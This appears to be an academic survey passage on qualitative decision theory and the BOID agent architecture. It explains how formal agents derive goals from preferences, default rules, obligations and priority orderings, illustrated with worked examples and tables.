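People who would rather drive still say "I want my umbrella if it's raining" without contradicting themselves. Boutilier explains that they usually cannot drive and have allowed for that. Such a statement is an expected preference, which means the listener must add to the condition whatever normally goes with it, whereas the condition of an ideal preference is read literally. For example, if the speaker normally has no car when it rains, "if it's raining" means "if it's raining and I am not driving".

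In *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (2003), Lang, van der Torre and Weydert keep QDT's two rankings but build expectation into every desire by comparing only the most normal worlds. In QDT itself, whoever translates a user's instructions has to work out which kind of preference the user meant, and the wording often doesn't make this clear.

### What the agent expects

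The normality ordering has a conditional of its own, with the same form as I:

A ⇒ B = U¬A ∨ E(A ∧ □N(A → B))

Boutilier treats "if A, then normally B" as a default rule, which is true when B holds in all the most normal worlds where A holds. Like preferences, default rules can have exceptions.

To see why an agent needs these rules, suppose that the user ranks the worlds of the umbrella example as follows.

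| Level | Weather | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Dry | Left at home |
| 2 | Rain | Taken |
| 3 | Dry | Taken |
| 4 (worst) | Rain | Left at home |

The agent knows only that it is cloudy. Clouds normally bring rain, and the agent should take that into account. An agent that looked only at preferences would leave the umbrella behind, because in the best cloudy world there is no rain and the umbrella is at home.

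Boutilier calls the agent's stock of facts its knowledge base, KB. The default closure of KB, written Cl(KB), contains everything that is normally true given those facts:

Cl(KB) = {α : KB ⇒ α}

A proposition α is then an ideal goal if I(α|Cl(KB)), that is, if α holds in all the most preferred worlds compatible with what the agent knows and expects. If the agent knows it is cloudy, the closure contains rain, and having the umbrella is an ideal goal. If the agent then learns that it will stay dry, the closure no longer contains rain, and leaving the umbrella behind becomes the goal instead.

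### What the agent can control

Ideal goals are still not a good guide to action. In the cloudy case they include "it rains", because it rains in every world the agent is considering. They also treat as fixed some things that the agent could change, as Boutilier shows with a robot that prepares an office before its owner arrives. The owner likes tea and a high thermostat setting on rainy days, coffee and a low setting on dry days, and cares more about the drink than the temperature. An extra drink does no harm. These preferences sort the possible worlds into four levels.

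| Level | Rainy day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Tea, thermostat high | Coffee, thermostat low |
| 2 | Tea, thermostat low | Coffee, thermostat high |
| 3 | No tea, thermostat high | No coffee, thermostat low |
| 4 (worst) | No tea, thermostat low | No coffee, thermostat high |

The robot knows that it is overcast, that the thermostat is low, and that there is neither coffee nor tea. It also has a default rule that it normally rains when it is overcast. Its default closure is therefore compatible with only one world, in which it is raining, the office is cold, and there is no tea. This is one of the worst worlds in the table, but since the closure leaves no alternative, the robot's ideal goals amount to leaving everything as it is.

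To correct this, Boutilier divides the atomic propositions into those the agent controls and those it does not. The robot controls coffee, tea and the thermostat, but not the sky or the rain. For each atom it controls, it has one action that makes the atom true and one that makes it false.

Compound propositions fall into three classes. A proposition is controllable if the agent can make it either true or false, whatever the values of the atoms outside the agent's control. It is influenceable if the agent can do this for at least some of those values, and uninfluenceable if the agent can never do this. For Alice, "Alice is at work or it snows" is influenceable but not controllable. If it doesn't snow, its truth depends on her, but if it snows, it is true whatever she does.

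The robot can now derive its goals in four steps:

1. It works out the default closure of everything it knows, which adds rain.
2. It keeps only the uninfluenceable beliefs, a set that Boutilier writes UI(KB). Here these are that it is overcast and that it will rain.
3. It finds the most preferred worlds where those beliefs are true, which are the ones with tea and a high thermostat.
4. It adopts as goals the controllable propositions that hold in all of them. Formally, α is a goal if it is controllable and I(α|UI(KB)).

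So the robot makes tea and turns the thermostat up. It may bring coffee as well, and a user who wants only one drink has to state that preference separately.

The first two steps have to come in this order because something the agent can change may also be evidence about something it can't change. In Boutilier's 1993 version of the example, a robot finds the thermostat set high. Normally that means the owner turned it up and wants it high. But if the owner stayed at home that morning, the caretaker probably turned it up, and the owner still wants it low. The robot must use the current setting to work out what the owner wants, then disregard it when deciding what the setting should be.

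This simple model of action assumes that the agent can set the atoms it controls in any combination. The man in Dastani and van der Torre's example, who can pay for only one of a debt, a holiday and a conference, could therefore acquire all three as goals. Boutilier leaves it to the planner to detect that the goals can't all be achieved together, after which the agent derives a new goal.

Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, raise another objection, that an agent in QDT that can sand a door can also "unsand" it. Suppose a user wants sanded doors lacquered and unsanded doors left alone, and the door is already sanded. Boutilier's second step discards the fact that it is sanded because the agent could change it. This leaves only two conditional goals, to lacquer the door if it is sanded and not to if it isn't. Cholvy and Garion let a designer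 list "sanded" as controllable without listing "not sanded". The sanding then counts as settled, and the agent lacquers the door. Many obligations also need this one-way control because they involve actions that can't be undone, as when Alice rings the office and can't take the call back.

The most serious limitation for Alice is that an action changes only its own atom. Suppose her designer adds the default rule "if Alice is not at work, she normally loses her job". At seven in the morning she is at home, so the first step adds the loss of her job to the default closure. She doesn't directly control whether she loses her job, so the second step keeps that conclusion. She then compares going to work with staying at home on the assumption that she has lost her job either way, and so she stays at home.

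Boutilier warns that default rules about controllable atoms must describe evidence, not causes. A note in the 1993 paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests a way around this restriction. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent might believe that if it cooperates, the other player normally will too. For that belief to influence the choice, the agent has to apply it after choosing, not before. In Jensen's method, the agent does this by considering what is normal given each option in turn.

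Even where the four steps apply, they treat default conclusions as if they were certain. The same reasoning would send an agent running across a freeway to save five minutes, because people normally reach the other side. Boutilier calculates how bad the error can be. Suppose the default conclusions are correct with probability at least 1 − ε, and each level of preference has a numerical utility. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst levels, and δ the smallest difference between neighbouring levels. If the agent knows or expects a definite value for every atom it does not control, then:

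- acting on the derived goals costs at most εΔ in expected utility, compared with the best possible action;
- those goals are guaranteed to be at least as good as any alternative if δ(1 − ε) ≥ εΔ.

With ε = 0.01, the second condition requires the full range of utilities to be no more than 99 times the smallest difference. That may hold for drinks and thermostats, but it may well fail if the smallest difference is a slightly more pleasant morning and the largest is keeping or losing a job. QDT cannot compare these differences because its rankings have no common measure. Judea Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) adds rough magnitudes to allow this comparison.

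### Deciding without the relevant facts

If the agent knows nothing about the weather, it has no useful defaults, and its uninfluenceable beliefs leave both rain and dry weather open. The best world in the umbrella table is then dry with no umbrella, so by the definition of a goal the agent leaves the umbrella at home. If it rains, the agent gets the worst of the four outcomes.

The agent has no probabilities to weigh, so it needs a strategy for such cases. Decision theorists have proposed several, but some require numerical utilities. Minimax regret, for instance, minimises the largest gap between what the agent gets and what it could have got, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart outcomes are. Boutilier finds two strategies that work with rankings alone.

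| Choice | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| Take the umbrella | Level 2 | Level 3 |

An agent using maximax, the optimistic strategy, chooses the action whose best outcome is best, so it leaves the umbrella. Under maximin, the cautious strategy, it takes the umbrella because that is the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

QDT can express both. Let K stand for the agent's uninfluenceable beliefs, and let a and b be two complete courses of action, each fixing every atom that the agent controls. By a theorem of Boutilier's, a is an optimistic best choice exactly when T(a|K). Tolerance is thus an optimistic notion when facts are missing, since a course of action is tolerable if it could lead to one of the best outcomes, however badly it might also turn out. For the cautious strategy, a is at least as good as b when:

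E(b ∧ K ∧ ¬◆P(a ∧ K))

In words, b has some possible outcome such that no possible outcome of a is worse.

The optimistic strategy also takes less computation. With n controllable atoms there are 2ⁿ courses of action, but a program can find one that is best by the optimistic standard with n tests. It checks whether making the first atom true is tolerable, fixes that atom accordingly, and moves on to the next, taking its earlier choices as given. The cautious strategy may require a search through every course of action. In the 1993 paper, Boutilier gave a shortcut that compares each course of action only with its own negation, but this test is too weak. The negation covers all the rival courses of action, so its worst outcome is the worst among all of them, and a course of action passes unless it has the worst outcome of all. The 1994 report instead says that a full search may be necessary.

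The choice of strategy can decide between a desire and an obligation. Suppose Alice would lose her job for staying at home only if her manager checks attendance today, and she has no idea whether that will happen. She prefers staying at home unnoticed to going to work, and going to work to being caught at home. With the same preferences, beliefs and rules, she stays at home under maximax, which compares the best outcome of each option, but goes to work under maximin, which compares the worst.

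Boutilier recommends optimism when a cooperative agent determines the unknown facts, and caution when an adversary does. The weather and a manager who checks at random are neither cooperative nor adversarial. An agent that expects no malice can still be cautious, but if several actions have equally good worst outcomes, it should choose among them by comparing their other outcomes.

The agent may also be able to find out more before acting. In QDT, an observation is worth making if some possible result would change the agent's choice. A cautious agent takes its umbrella unless it gets good news, so ringing the weather office helps only if the forecast could be dry. An optimistic agent changes its mind only on bad news. Two observations can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. If either of two managers might check attendance, a cautious Alice still goes to work after learning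 that one of them is away, but stays at home if she learns that both are.

### What the preference ranking stands for

QDT has only one preference ordering. Boutilier says it can represent personal utility, moral norms, legal codes or some combination, and in the 1993 paper "obligation" can also cover the goals a designer sets for a machine. The definitions are the same whichever it represents, so Alice's designer has to decide whether her obligations belong in the ordering.

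If the ranking of worlds describes only what Alice would like, her duty to her employer has to enter the decision in some other way. Cholvy and Garion instead adapt Boutilier's logic to rank worlds only by how well the worlds comply with the rules, from most to least ideal. This ranking leaves out Alice's wish to stay at home.

A combined ranking includes both considerations, but the designer has to decide which one wins when worlds differ in whether Alice goes to work. That resolves the conflict before the agent starts to reason. Like any connected ranking, it also can't record that there was a conflict. The designer could rank the two options equally, which makes both tolerable, but the ranking would then be the same for an Alice who is torn between going to work and staying in bed as for one who doesn't care which she does. Boutilier mentions a variant of I(B|A) that can state conflicting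 preferences consistently, though QDT does not use it.

A single formal framework can also keep rules and wishes separate. In *Exigences, réglementations et contraintes*, Cholvy and Garion rank an agent's demands by priority, then look for the most preferred demands compatible with the regulations and the facts of the domain. If the regulations require Alice to be at work, they override her demand to stay at home, however highly she ranks it.

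## Building the orderings from simple rules

A designer can rank four worlds by hand, but not thousands. Rules such as "if it snows, I prefer to stay at home" are more natural to write. Under this rule, the agent stays at home in the best snowy worlds, but the rest of the ranking is left open, so many orderings can satisfy the same rules.

Boutilier shows why gaps in the rules matter with the example of an agent whose only rule is to paint blemished parts. If the agent knows only that a part is blemished, it can conclude that it should paint it. If it also learns that the part is going to a certain warehouse, it can no longer draw that conclusion, because the rule is consistent with an exception for that warehouse. If painting requires moving equipment to one of three places, the agent cannot show that any of the three is tolerable, so it cannot decide what to do. To act, it needs an assumption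 about everything the rules leave out.

### Ranking worlds as high as the rules allow

Judea Pearl developed a method called System Z in 1990 for default rules, and Boutilier applies it to preferences. It places every world as high in the ordering as the rules permit. A world fulfils the rule "if A, then B" when A and B are both true, and breaks it when A is true and B is false. The method has three steps:

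1. Find every rule that some world fulfils without breaking any rule in the set. These rules have rank 0.
2. Set them aside and repeat the test with the rules that are left. The rules found this time have rank 1, and so on until none remain.
3. Put the worlds that break no rule on the top level. Place every other world by the highest-ranked rule it breaks: on the second level if that rule has rank 0, on the third if it has rank 1, and so on.

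Jensen gives Alice four preferences: that it does not snow, that she stays at home if it snows, that she is not fired, and that she leaves early if she is at work. There are eight possible worlds, because she cannot be at work if she has been fired and cannot leave early if she never went in.

Three of her rules have rank 0, because she fulfils all three and breaks nothing on a clear day when she goes to work, leaves early and keeps her job. The snow rule has rank 1, because any world that fulfils it is snowy and so breaks "no snow". System Z puts the clear day when she leaves work early and the clear day when she stays at home and keeps her job at the top. The two worlds where she works in the snow are at the bottom, and the other four tie in the middle.

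System Z derives priorities from the rules themselves, so the designer does not have to specify that the snow rule takes priority over the general preference for no snow. The same set of rules always produces the same ordering.

### Assuming preference or assuming indifference

Boutilier defends System Z by appealing to how the agent uses the ranking. In any situation, the agent aims for the most preferred worlds that are still possible. A rule to paint blemished parts restricts these to worlds where the blemished part gets painted. System Z adds no further restriction, so the agent may move the equipment to any of the three places. If the method had ranked one of these places below the others, the agent would have had to avoid it, even though no rule required that. Boutilier calls this assumption "only preferring", meaning that the agent cares only about what it can derive from the stated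 preferences.

In *Qualitative Decision Theory*, Tan and Pearl (1994) describe a different framework in which a user can state how strong a desire is as well as the condition under which it holds. Boutilier reports that Tan and Pearl argue that worlds the rules don't mention should tend toward indifference rather than preference. This requires a scale with a neutral point between good and bad, like the one in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, which runs from very undesirable through bearable to very desirable. Boutilier's rankings have no neutral point, so a world can be better or worse than another but not good, bad or neutral in itself. The same is true of outcomes in classical decision theory.

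Boutilier claims that drifting toward indifference would restrict the agent's goals without justification. This objection would be strong if the drift made the agent treat the three places differently. But a neutral level could presumably hold all three, leaving the agent as free to choose as under System Z.

Boutilier also objects to how Tan and Pearl interpret conditional desires. If a user says "if I have tea or coffee, I prefer tea", their interpretation requires having neither drink to rank low, while in QDT the statement implies nothing about having neither. Their system also has no account of what the agent can control.

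Tan and Pearl compare only worlds that are alike in every other respect. This makes a general desire contradict any exception to it, so *Qualitative Decision Theory* refines the earlier version of the framework to let more specific desires override general ones. A designer may also want to interpret rules in different ways. Kaci and van der Torre, in *Algorithms for a Nonmonotonic Logic of Preferences*, study how to compute orderings from several kinds of preference.

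### Two independent preferences

Boutilier acknowledges a flaw in System Z. Suppose an agent has two unrelated preferences, for A and for B. Once B is false, System Z makes A and not-A equally tolerable, because every world without B already violates a rule of rank 0, and violating another rule of the same rank doesn't move it any lower.

Alice's preferences for no snow and for keeping her job are unrelated in this way. If it snows and she stays at home, System Z ranks being fired and keeping her job equally. "Only preferring" was meant to stop the agent from caring about things nobody had mentioned, but here it also stops Alice from caring about her job, which she did mention.

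The usual fix is to count broken rules. Lehmann's *Another perspective on default reasoning* proposes the lexicographic closure, which compares two worlds by how many rules of the highest rank each breaks and, if the numbers are equal, moves to the next rank down. A world where Alice stays home on a snowy day and keeps her job breaks one of her rules, while the same world without the job breaks two, so the first ranks higher.

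Lehmann points out that counting broken rules makes the result depend on how the designer writes them. If Alice's designer combined two rules into "no snow and not fired", breaking either part would count the same as breaking both, so if it snowed, she would again be indifferent to losing her job.

### Jensen's algorithm

Jensen builds the ordering by applying one rule at a time:

1. **Collect the relevant atoms.** The program starts with the atoms in the agent's influences, and adds every atom that shares a rule with one it already has. For Alice it starts with "work", and the rules lead it to "snow" and "early". Her own rules never connect "fired" to anything else, so that atom comes from the rules about what people expect, such as "if she works, she is normally not fired".
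2. **Generate the possible worlds.** Four atoms give 16 combinations. The designer lists the impossible ones, which here removes four worlds where Alice is both fired and at work and four where she leaves early without being at work.
3. **Score the rules.** Each atom in a rule counts one point, as does each "not", "and" or "or". A rule without a condition loses a point. The program sorts the rules from the highest score to the lowest, so that the most specific normally come first.
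4. **Raise the worlds that fulfil the rule.** Every world starts with the value 1, and higher values are better. For the rule "if A, then B", the program takes all the worlds with A and B that no earlier rule has locked, and gives them a value one above the current maximum. If there are none, it rejects the rule.
5. **Lock the worlds that break it.** The program locks each world with A and not-B below the worlds it has just raised. No later rule can raise a locked world.

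The order in which the program applies the rules matters because general rules can block specific ones. If the program applied "no snow" first, it would lock every snowy world. It would then reject "stay at home if it snows" because that rule would have no world to raise.

Alice's snow rule scores 3 and "leave early if at work" scores 2. "Not fired" and "no snow" both score 1, so the algorithm doesn't determine which comes first. Applying "not fired" before "no snow" reproduces the ordering Jensen published. The table gives the value of each world after each rule.

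| World | Start | Home if snow | Early if at work | Not fired | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, leaves early, no snow | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Home, no snow, not fired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Home, snow, not fired | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Home, snow, fired | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Home, no snow, fired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work, full day, no snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work, leaves early, snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
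| Work, full day, snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second rule raises only one of the two worlds where Alice leaves early, because the snow rule has already locked the other.

Jensen proves that the finished ordering respects every rule that the program applied successfully. When the program applies a rule, it moves the worlds that fulfil the rule to the top and locks the worlds that break it below them. Later rules can raise worlds that fulfil the earlier rule but not worlds that break it, so the best worlds that meet the earlier rule's condition still fulfil it.

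The proof covers only those best worlds, and some of the rankings below them are strange. Alice ranks being fired on a snowy day above working a full day in clear weather, which none of her rules imply. She also ranks being fired in the snow above being fired on a clear day, although she dislikes snow. This happens because the snow rule raised the snowy world early, and "not fired" then locked both worlds, so "no snow" could not raise the clear one.

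### When two rules have the same score

If the program applies "no snow" before "not fired", it again accepts all four rules, but the ordering changes below the top level. In the next table, level 1 is best. The last two columns give the results of System Z and Lehmann's rule counting for the same preferences.

| World | "Not fired" before "no snow" | "No snow" before "not fired" | System Z | Rule counting |
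|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, leaves early, no snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home, no snow, not fired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home, snow, not fired | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Home, snow, fired | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Home, no snow, fired | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Work, full day, no snow | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Work, leaves early, snow | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Work, full day, snow | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In the second ordering, losing her job on a clear day is better for Alice than keeping it on a snowy one. When she is at home in the snow, she is indifferent to whether she is fired, as she is under System Z.

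Jensen illustrates the problem with two unconditional rules, one for A and one for B. If the algorithm applies the rule for A first, the best world has both A and B, the next has A alone, and the two worlds without A tie at the bottom. An agent with this ordering still prefers A when B has failed, but is indifferent to B when A has failed. Applying the rule for B first reverses this, so either order removes only half of System Z's flaw.

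Jensen argues that either ordering is usable because both satisfy the rules, but would like a deterministic procedure. But an agent that compares outcomes below the top level may choose differently depending on which ordering it uses.

The names of the atoms can also determine the order. If the designer replaced "fired" with its opposite, "employed", the rule "not fired" would become "employed" and its score would drop from 1 to 0. The program would then always apply "no snow" first and produce the second ordering, even though Alice's preferences were the same. The change would not affect System Z or rule counting, because they depend on which worlds fulfil a rule, not on how many symbols it contains.

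### When the program rejects a rule

The score can also get specificity wrong. Of the rules "if it rains or snows, take the car" and "if it snows, do not take the car", the second is more specific, but it scores 3 and the first scores 4. The program applies the general rule first, which locks every snowy world without the car, so it rejects the exception. It would accept both rules in the opposite order. Jensen suggests that an agent whose rule has been rejected could retry with the equally general rules in a different order, but that would not help here because the scores differ.

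If every order leads to a rejection, Jensen takes this as a sign that some of the rules contradict each other, which may be too quick. Suppose a user would like tea and would like coffee, but does not want both. The program applies "not both" first, then one of the drinks, and rejects the other. QDT would also treat the three preferences as inconsistent, since a preference for each drink implies a preference for the two together. Boella and van der Torre report in *A Non-Monotonic Logic for Specifying and Querying Preferences* that Bacchus and Grove argued in 1996 that a logic should allow such combinations. Boella and van der Torre respond with a minimal logic in which any set of stated preferences is consistent, and add a separate mechanism for drawing conclusions from them. Jensen's program could drop one of the drinks without telling the user, so it should at least report which rules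 it has rejected.

### The ordering of what is expected

The same algorithm produces the normality ordering, and this is where Alice's obligation has its effect. None of her four preferences mentions a duty to work. Jensen instead gives five rules about what normally happens:

- people go to work;
- if it snows, they stay at home and are not fired;
- if they stay at home when it is not snowing, they are fired;
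- they do not leave early;
- if they work, they are not fired.

The most expected world is then a full day at work in clear weather. Two worlds tie for second. In one, the agent stays at home in the snow and keeps the job, and in the other, the agent stays at home on a clear day and loses it. Leaving work early on a clear day comes next, and the other four worlds share the bottom level. The two rules about staying at home both score 6, but this time the tie doesn't matter because either order gives the same result.

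### The number of worlds

Each atom doubles the number of worlds, so twenty atoms give more than a million combinations before the program removes the impossible ones. Jensen tries to keep the number of atoms small by building a separate model for each decision. A model for Alice's decision about a family party, for example, leaves out her preferences about work. But a single rule that mentions both work and the party would add the atoms of one model to the other. Jensen accepts that the method may be inefficient in more complex cases.

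Methods that rank the rules can avoid listing the worlds. In *Reasoning with Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992) study a relative of System Z in which rules can have different degrees of firmness. They show that a program can rank n rules using on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests, and that answering a query then takes about log n more. Each test can be slow in the worst case, but the number of tests does not double with every new atom, as the number of worlds does. Rule counting gives Alice a more sensible ordering than System Z does, but it is computationally harder. Lehmann reports that the lexicographic closure is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard.

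## Ranking desires and obligations by kind

The BOID architecture, by Broersen and colleagues, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each of these four components has its own rules, and the designer ranks the rules by priority. When a desire conflicts with an obligation, the program follows the higher-priority rule, so it never has to list or rank possible worlds. It makes this choice while working out the agent's goals, whereas some other architectures use norms only later, to filter plans.

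### How the program builds a set of goals

Every rule has the form a → b. In the belief component, this means "if a, the agent believes b". In the obligation component, it means that if a is among the agent's conclusions and b is consistent with them, b ought to be a goal too. A rule can also have no condition, like Alice's desire to stay at home.

A priority function, written ρ, gives each rule an integer. In the version by Dastani and van der Torre, which the examples below follow, higher numbers go first. The original 2001 paper uses the opposite convention. The program then takes these steps:

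1. Start with the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find the applicable rules. A rule a → b is applicable if the current set entails a but does not yet entail either b or ¬b.
3. Take the applicable rule with the highest priority and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Return to step 2 with the larger set, and stop when no rule is applicable. The finished set is an extension.

Because the program checks all the rules again after each addition, a conclusion from one component can trigger a rule in another. Suppose Alice's desire to stay at home has put ¬w, "Alice does not go to work", into the set. The obligation rule ¬w → c, "if she is not at work, she ought to ring the office", then applies, so the program adds c, the phone call. BOID feeds Alice's decision back in during the calculation, whereas with the logics of obligation the designer had to add it as a fact to get this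 result.

The program applies high-priority rules first and never removes a conclusion, so their conclusions can block those of lower-priority rules but not the reverse.

A rule also has no effect until its condition is in the set. Suppose Alice wants to ring the office if it snows and is obliged to ring if it does not. She has a reason to ring either way, but neither rule applies if she doesn't know whether it is snowing. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, observe that the agent would need a control loop that reasons by cases. Programmers seldom implement this because generating the cases is complex.

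### A cheap room or a close one

Dastani and van der Torre illustrate the procedure with an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. If it goes, it has an obligation to take a cheap room and a desire to stay close to the conference site. It believes that no room is both cheap and close.

| Priority | Component | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Belief | In Washington and in a cheap room → not close to the site |
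| 4 | Belief | In Washington and close to the site → not in a cheap room |
| 3 | Intention | Go to Washington |
| 2 | Obligation | In Washington → in a cheap room |
| 1 | Desire | In Washington → close to the site |

The agent has no observations, so the set starts empty. The intention is the only rule without a condition, so the program applies it first and adds "in Washington". That makes both the obligation and the desire applicable. The obligation has the higher number, so the program adds "in a cheap room". The first belief rule then adds "not close to the site", which blocks the desire. This social agent therefore takes a cheap room that is not close to the site.

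If the designer swaps the last two priorities, the program applies the desire first and adds "close to the site". The second belief rule then adds "not in a cheap room", which blocks the obligation. This agent is selfish, and it stays close to the site and pays more.

The priorities printed in the paper differ slightly from those in the table. The paper gives the desire 3 and the intention 1, which would produce the selfish result, but the accompanying text describes a social agent, so the table follows the text.

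### Equal priorities and the choice between extensions

The designer can also give the obligation and the desire the same number. The program then makes a copy of the set for each rule and continues with both copies. One becomes the extension with the cheap room, and the other becomes the extension with the close room. If two tied rules are compatible, the copies normally end up identical, so the agent still has a single extension.

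Ties can take a lot of computation, since ten separate conflicts like this one would produce 1,024 extensions. In practice, the program calculates only as many as it can before the agent runs out of resources.

Broersen and colleagues add a component that selects one extension and sends it to the planner. If the planner cannot find a feasible plan for it, the component sends the next-best extension. The extension the agent adopts becomes its prior intentions in the next round of deliberation.

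The agent waits for complete extensions because a choice may have consequences outside the immediate conflict. Broersen and colleagues take an example from Frank Dignum and others in which Al is obliged to do a task for Bob and an incompatible task for Chris. If he won't do Bob's task, he also ought to tell Bob. Bob's task may be trivial, but if Al fails to tell him, people may think Al is unreliable. Comparing only the two tasks would leave this out. In BOID, one extension contains Bob's task, and the other contains Chris's task and the message to Bob.

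It is much less clear how the component should select an extension. Broersen and colleagues list several strategies, such as choosing one at random or choosing the one with the most beliefs, the most desires, or the most overlap with the others. They acknowledge that all of these have drawbacks, but an agent still has to act. None of the strategies depends on how good or bad an outcome would be. An agent that counted desires would give a night in a better hotel the same weight as keeping its job. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules but leave this for later work.

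### Realistic, stable, social and selfish agents

An agent type is a constraint on the priority function. If all the rules of one component come before all the rules of the next, the designer can write the type as a string of letters. For example, BIOD means beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. There are 24 ways to order the four components. An agent is realistic if beliefs come first, as they do in six of these orders.

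| Order | Intentions or desires first? | Obligations or desires first? |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Intentions (stable) | Obligations (social) |
| BOID | Intentions (stable) | Obligations (social) |
| BODI | Desires | Obligations (social) |
| BIDO | Intentions (stable) | Desires (selfish) |
| BDIO | Desires | Desires (selfish) |
| BDOI | Desires | Desires (selfish) |

A stable agent can therefore be social or selfish, but no agent can be both. The table uses Dastani and van der Torre's definition of "stable". In the 2001 paper, a stable agent's intentions must also override its obligations, so BOID does not count as stable.

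Dastani and van der Torre argue that agent types are useful when a designer cannot predict which situations the agent will meet and so has to specify its behaviour in general terms. The types' names can be misleading, because a selfish agent still fulfils every obligation that does not conflict with its desires, and a social agent of type BIOD can break an obligation because of an earlier intention. If such an agent has planned to go to the cinema and then acquires an obligation to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless it reconsiders.

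A designer may also leave part of the order open. Broersen and colleagues call an agent super-selfish if its desires override both its intentions and its obligations, with no ranking between intentions and obligations. If such an agent intends to attend a conference but is obliged to visit its mother-in-law the same weekend, the ranking does not settle the conflict. The agent gets two extensions and has to select one.

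Beliefs come first to prevent wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants a long holiday, believes it can't get time off, and believes that without time off there will be no holiday. If beliefs come first, the program adds "no time off" and "no holiday", which blocks the desire. If desires come first, "holiday" is already in the set when the program reaches the beliefs. It can still add "no time off", but not "no holiday", so the agent plans a holiday despite believing it can't get time off.

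Letting beliefs override desires can stop an agent from acting to change things if the rules don't mention time. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, an agent believes that a fence is white and wants it to be green. If beliefs always overrode desires, the agent could never decide to paint the fence. The conflict disappears once the designer writes the belief as "white now" and the desire as "green later".

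### Is a fixed type too rigid?

Jensen (2012) considers this kind of ordering for Alice. If her desires rank above her obligations, she is selfish and stays at home. Jensen objects that a fixed agent type is too rigid, since even a selfish agent should mind losing her job.

BOID can represent more of Alice's case than this objection implies. Let j mean "Alice keeps her job". She has a desire for ¬w, a desire for j, and an obligation to bring about w. She also believes ¬w → ¬j, "if she does not go to work, she loses her job". Because she is selfish, both desires rank above the obligation. The result depends on how the designer ranks the two desires against each other and whether she also believes j → w, "if she keeps her job, she goes to work".

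| Belief rules | Higher-ranked desire | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬w → ¬j | Stay at home | Stays at home and loses her job |
| ¬w → ¬j | Keep her job | Stays at home and keeps her job |
| ¬w → ¬j and j → w | Stay at home | Stays at home and loses her job |
| ¬w → ¬j and j → w | Keep her job | Goes to work and keeps her job |
| ¬w → ¬j and j → w | Neither | One extension where she stays at home and loses her job, and one where she goes to work and keeps it |

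In the first row, the extension includes the loss of her job, so she does foresee it. But the program adds this belief only after adding ¬w, and it never revises earlier steps. The belief therefore blocks her desire to keep her job but doesn't affect her decision to stay at home.

The second row gives a worse result. The program adds j first, then adds ¬w because nothing in the set rules it out. Her belief that she will then lose her job (¬w → ¬j) no longer applies because j is already in the set. Alice engages in wishful thinking even though her beliefs have the highest priority. BOID does not apply rules backwards, so it can't infer w from j unless the designer also writes the rule j → w. The conference example works because it has a belief rule for each direction.

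With both belief rules and the right ranking of desires, a selfish Alice goes to work to keep her job. Jensen's objection therefore doesn't refute the architecture, but it shows that knowing an agent is "selfish" is not enough for a designer to predict what it will do.

An unconditional belief that Alice normally keeps her job would cause the same wishful thinking as in the second row. The program would add j at the start, and no later decision could remove it. This even satisfies the definition of realism that Broersen and colleagues propose in the 2005 paper, which says that adding a desire must not switch off any belief rule the agent would otherwise apply. If Alice stayed at home and expected to lose her job, she would fail this test, because her desire would have switched off the belief that she normally keeps it. Broersen and colleagues use abstract examples and assume that every conflict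 between a belief and a desire is real. For Alice, the designer should replace the unconditional belief with "if she goes to work, she keeps her job".

Dastani and van der Torre also answer the charge of rigidity. They note that an agent may rank some obligations above some desires, and other desires above other obligations. A designer can divide each component into smaller ones and rank those. Alice might put safety rules first, then her own comfort, and then office attendance. She would be neither social nor selfish overall, but the program would run as before.

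The ranking stays the same when the stakes change. If Alice's comfort outranks her attendance, it does so whether she has a broken leg or just wants to sleep in. The designer can write a separate, higher-priority rule for the broken leg, but has to think of it beforehand. The program also can't add up several considerations. Suppose that by staying at home Alice would lose a day's pay, a promotion and a colleague's goodwill, and that keeping each of these ranks just below her comfort. She would still stay at home because, as in Hansen's logics, a higher rule defeats any number of lower ones. Belief rules have no degrees, so the program must either treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal as a normal consequence or ignore it.

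### Deriving goals from an ordered list of outcomes

In BOID, the designer has to classify each motive as a desire, an obligation or an intention before the program can rank it. Governatori and colleagues start with a single list of acceptable outcomes, ranked by the agent's preference. They derive the agent's desires, goals and intentions from this list using defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger rule or a known fact defeats it.

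In their example, an agent is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. It would most like to visit John, failing that to visit its parents, and failing that to watch a film at home. The designer writes this as one rule:

saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch a film

The symbol ⊙ means that the outcome after it is a fallback for the one before it. All three outcomes are desires, and visiting John is the goal. The agent's intention is the first outcome on the list that its beliefs allow, and its social intention is the first that both its beliefs and its obligations allow.

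| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home and may have visitors | Visit John | Visit John | Visit John |
| John is away | Visit John | Visit parents | Visit parents |
| John is under house arrest and the law forbids visits | Visit John | Visit John | Visit parents |

Obligation rules can use the same symbol, so a single rule can hold a chain of contrary-to-duty obligations, each applying when the one before it is violated. For example, a driver ought not to cause damage, a driver who does ought to pay compensation, and one who fails to pay faces foreclosure.

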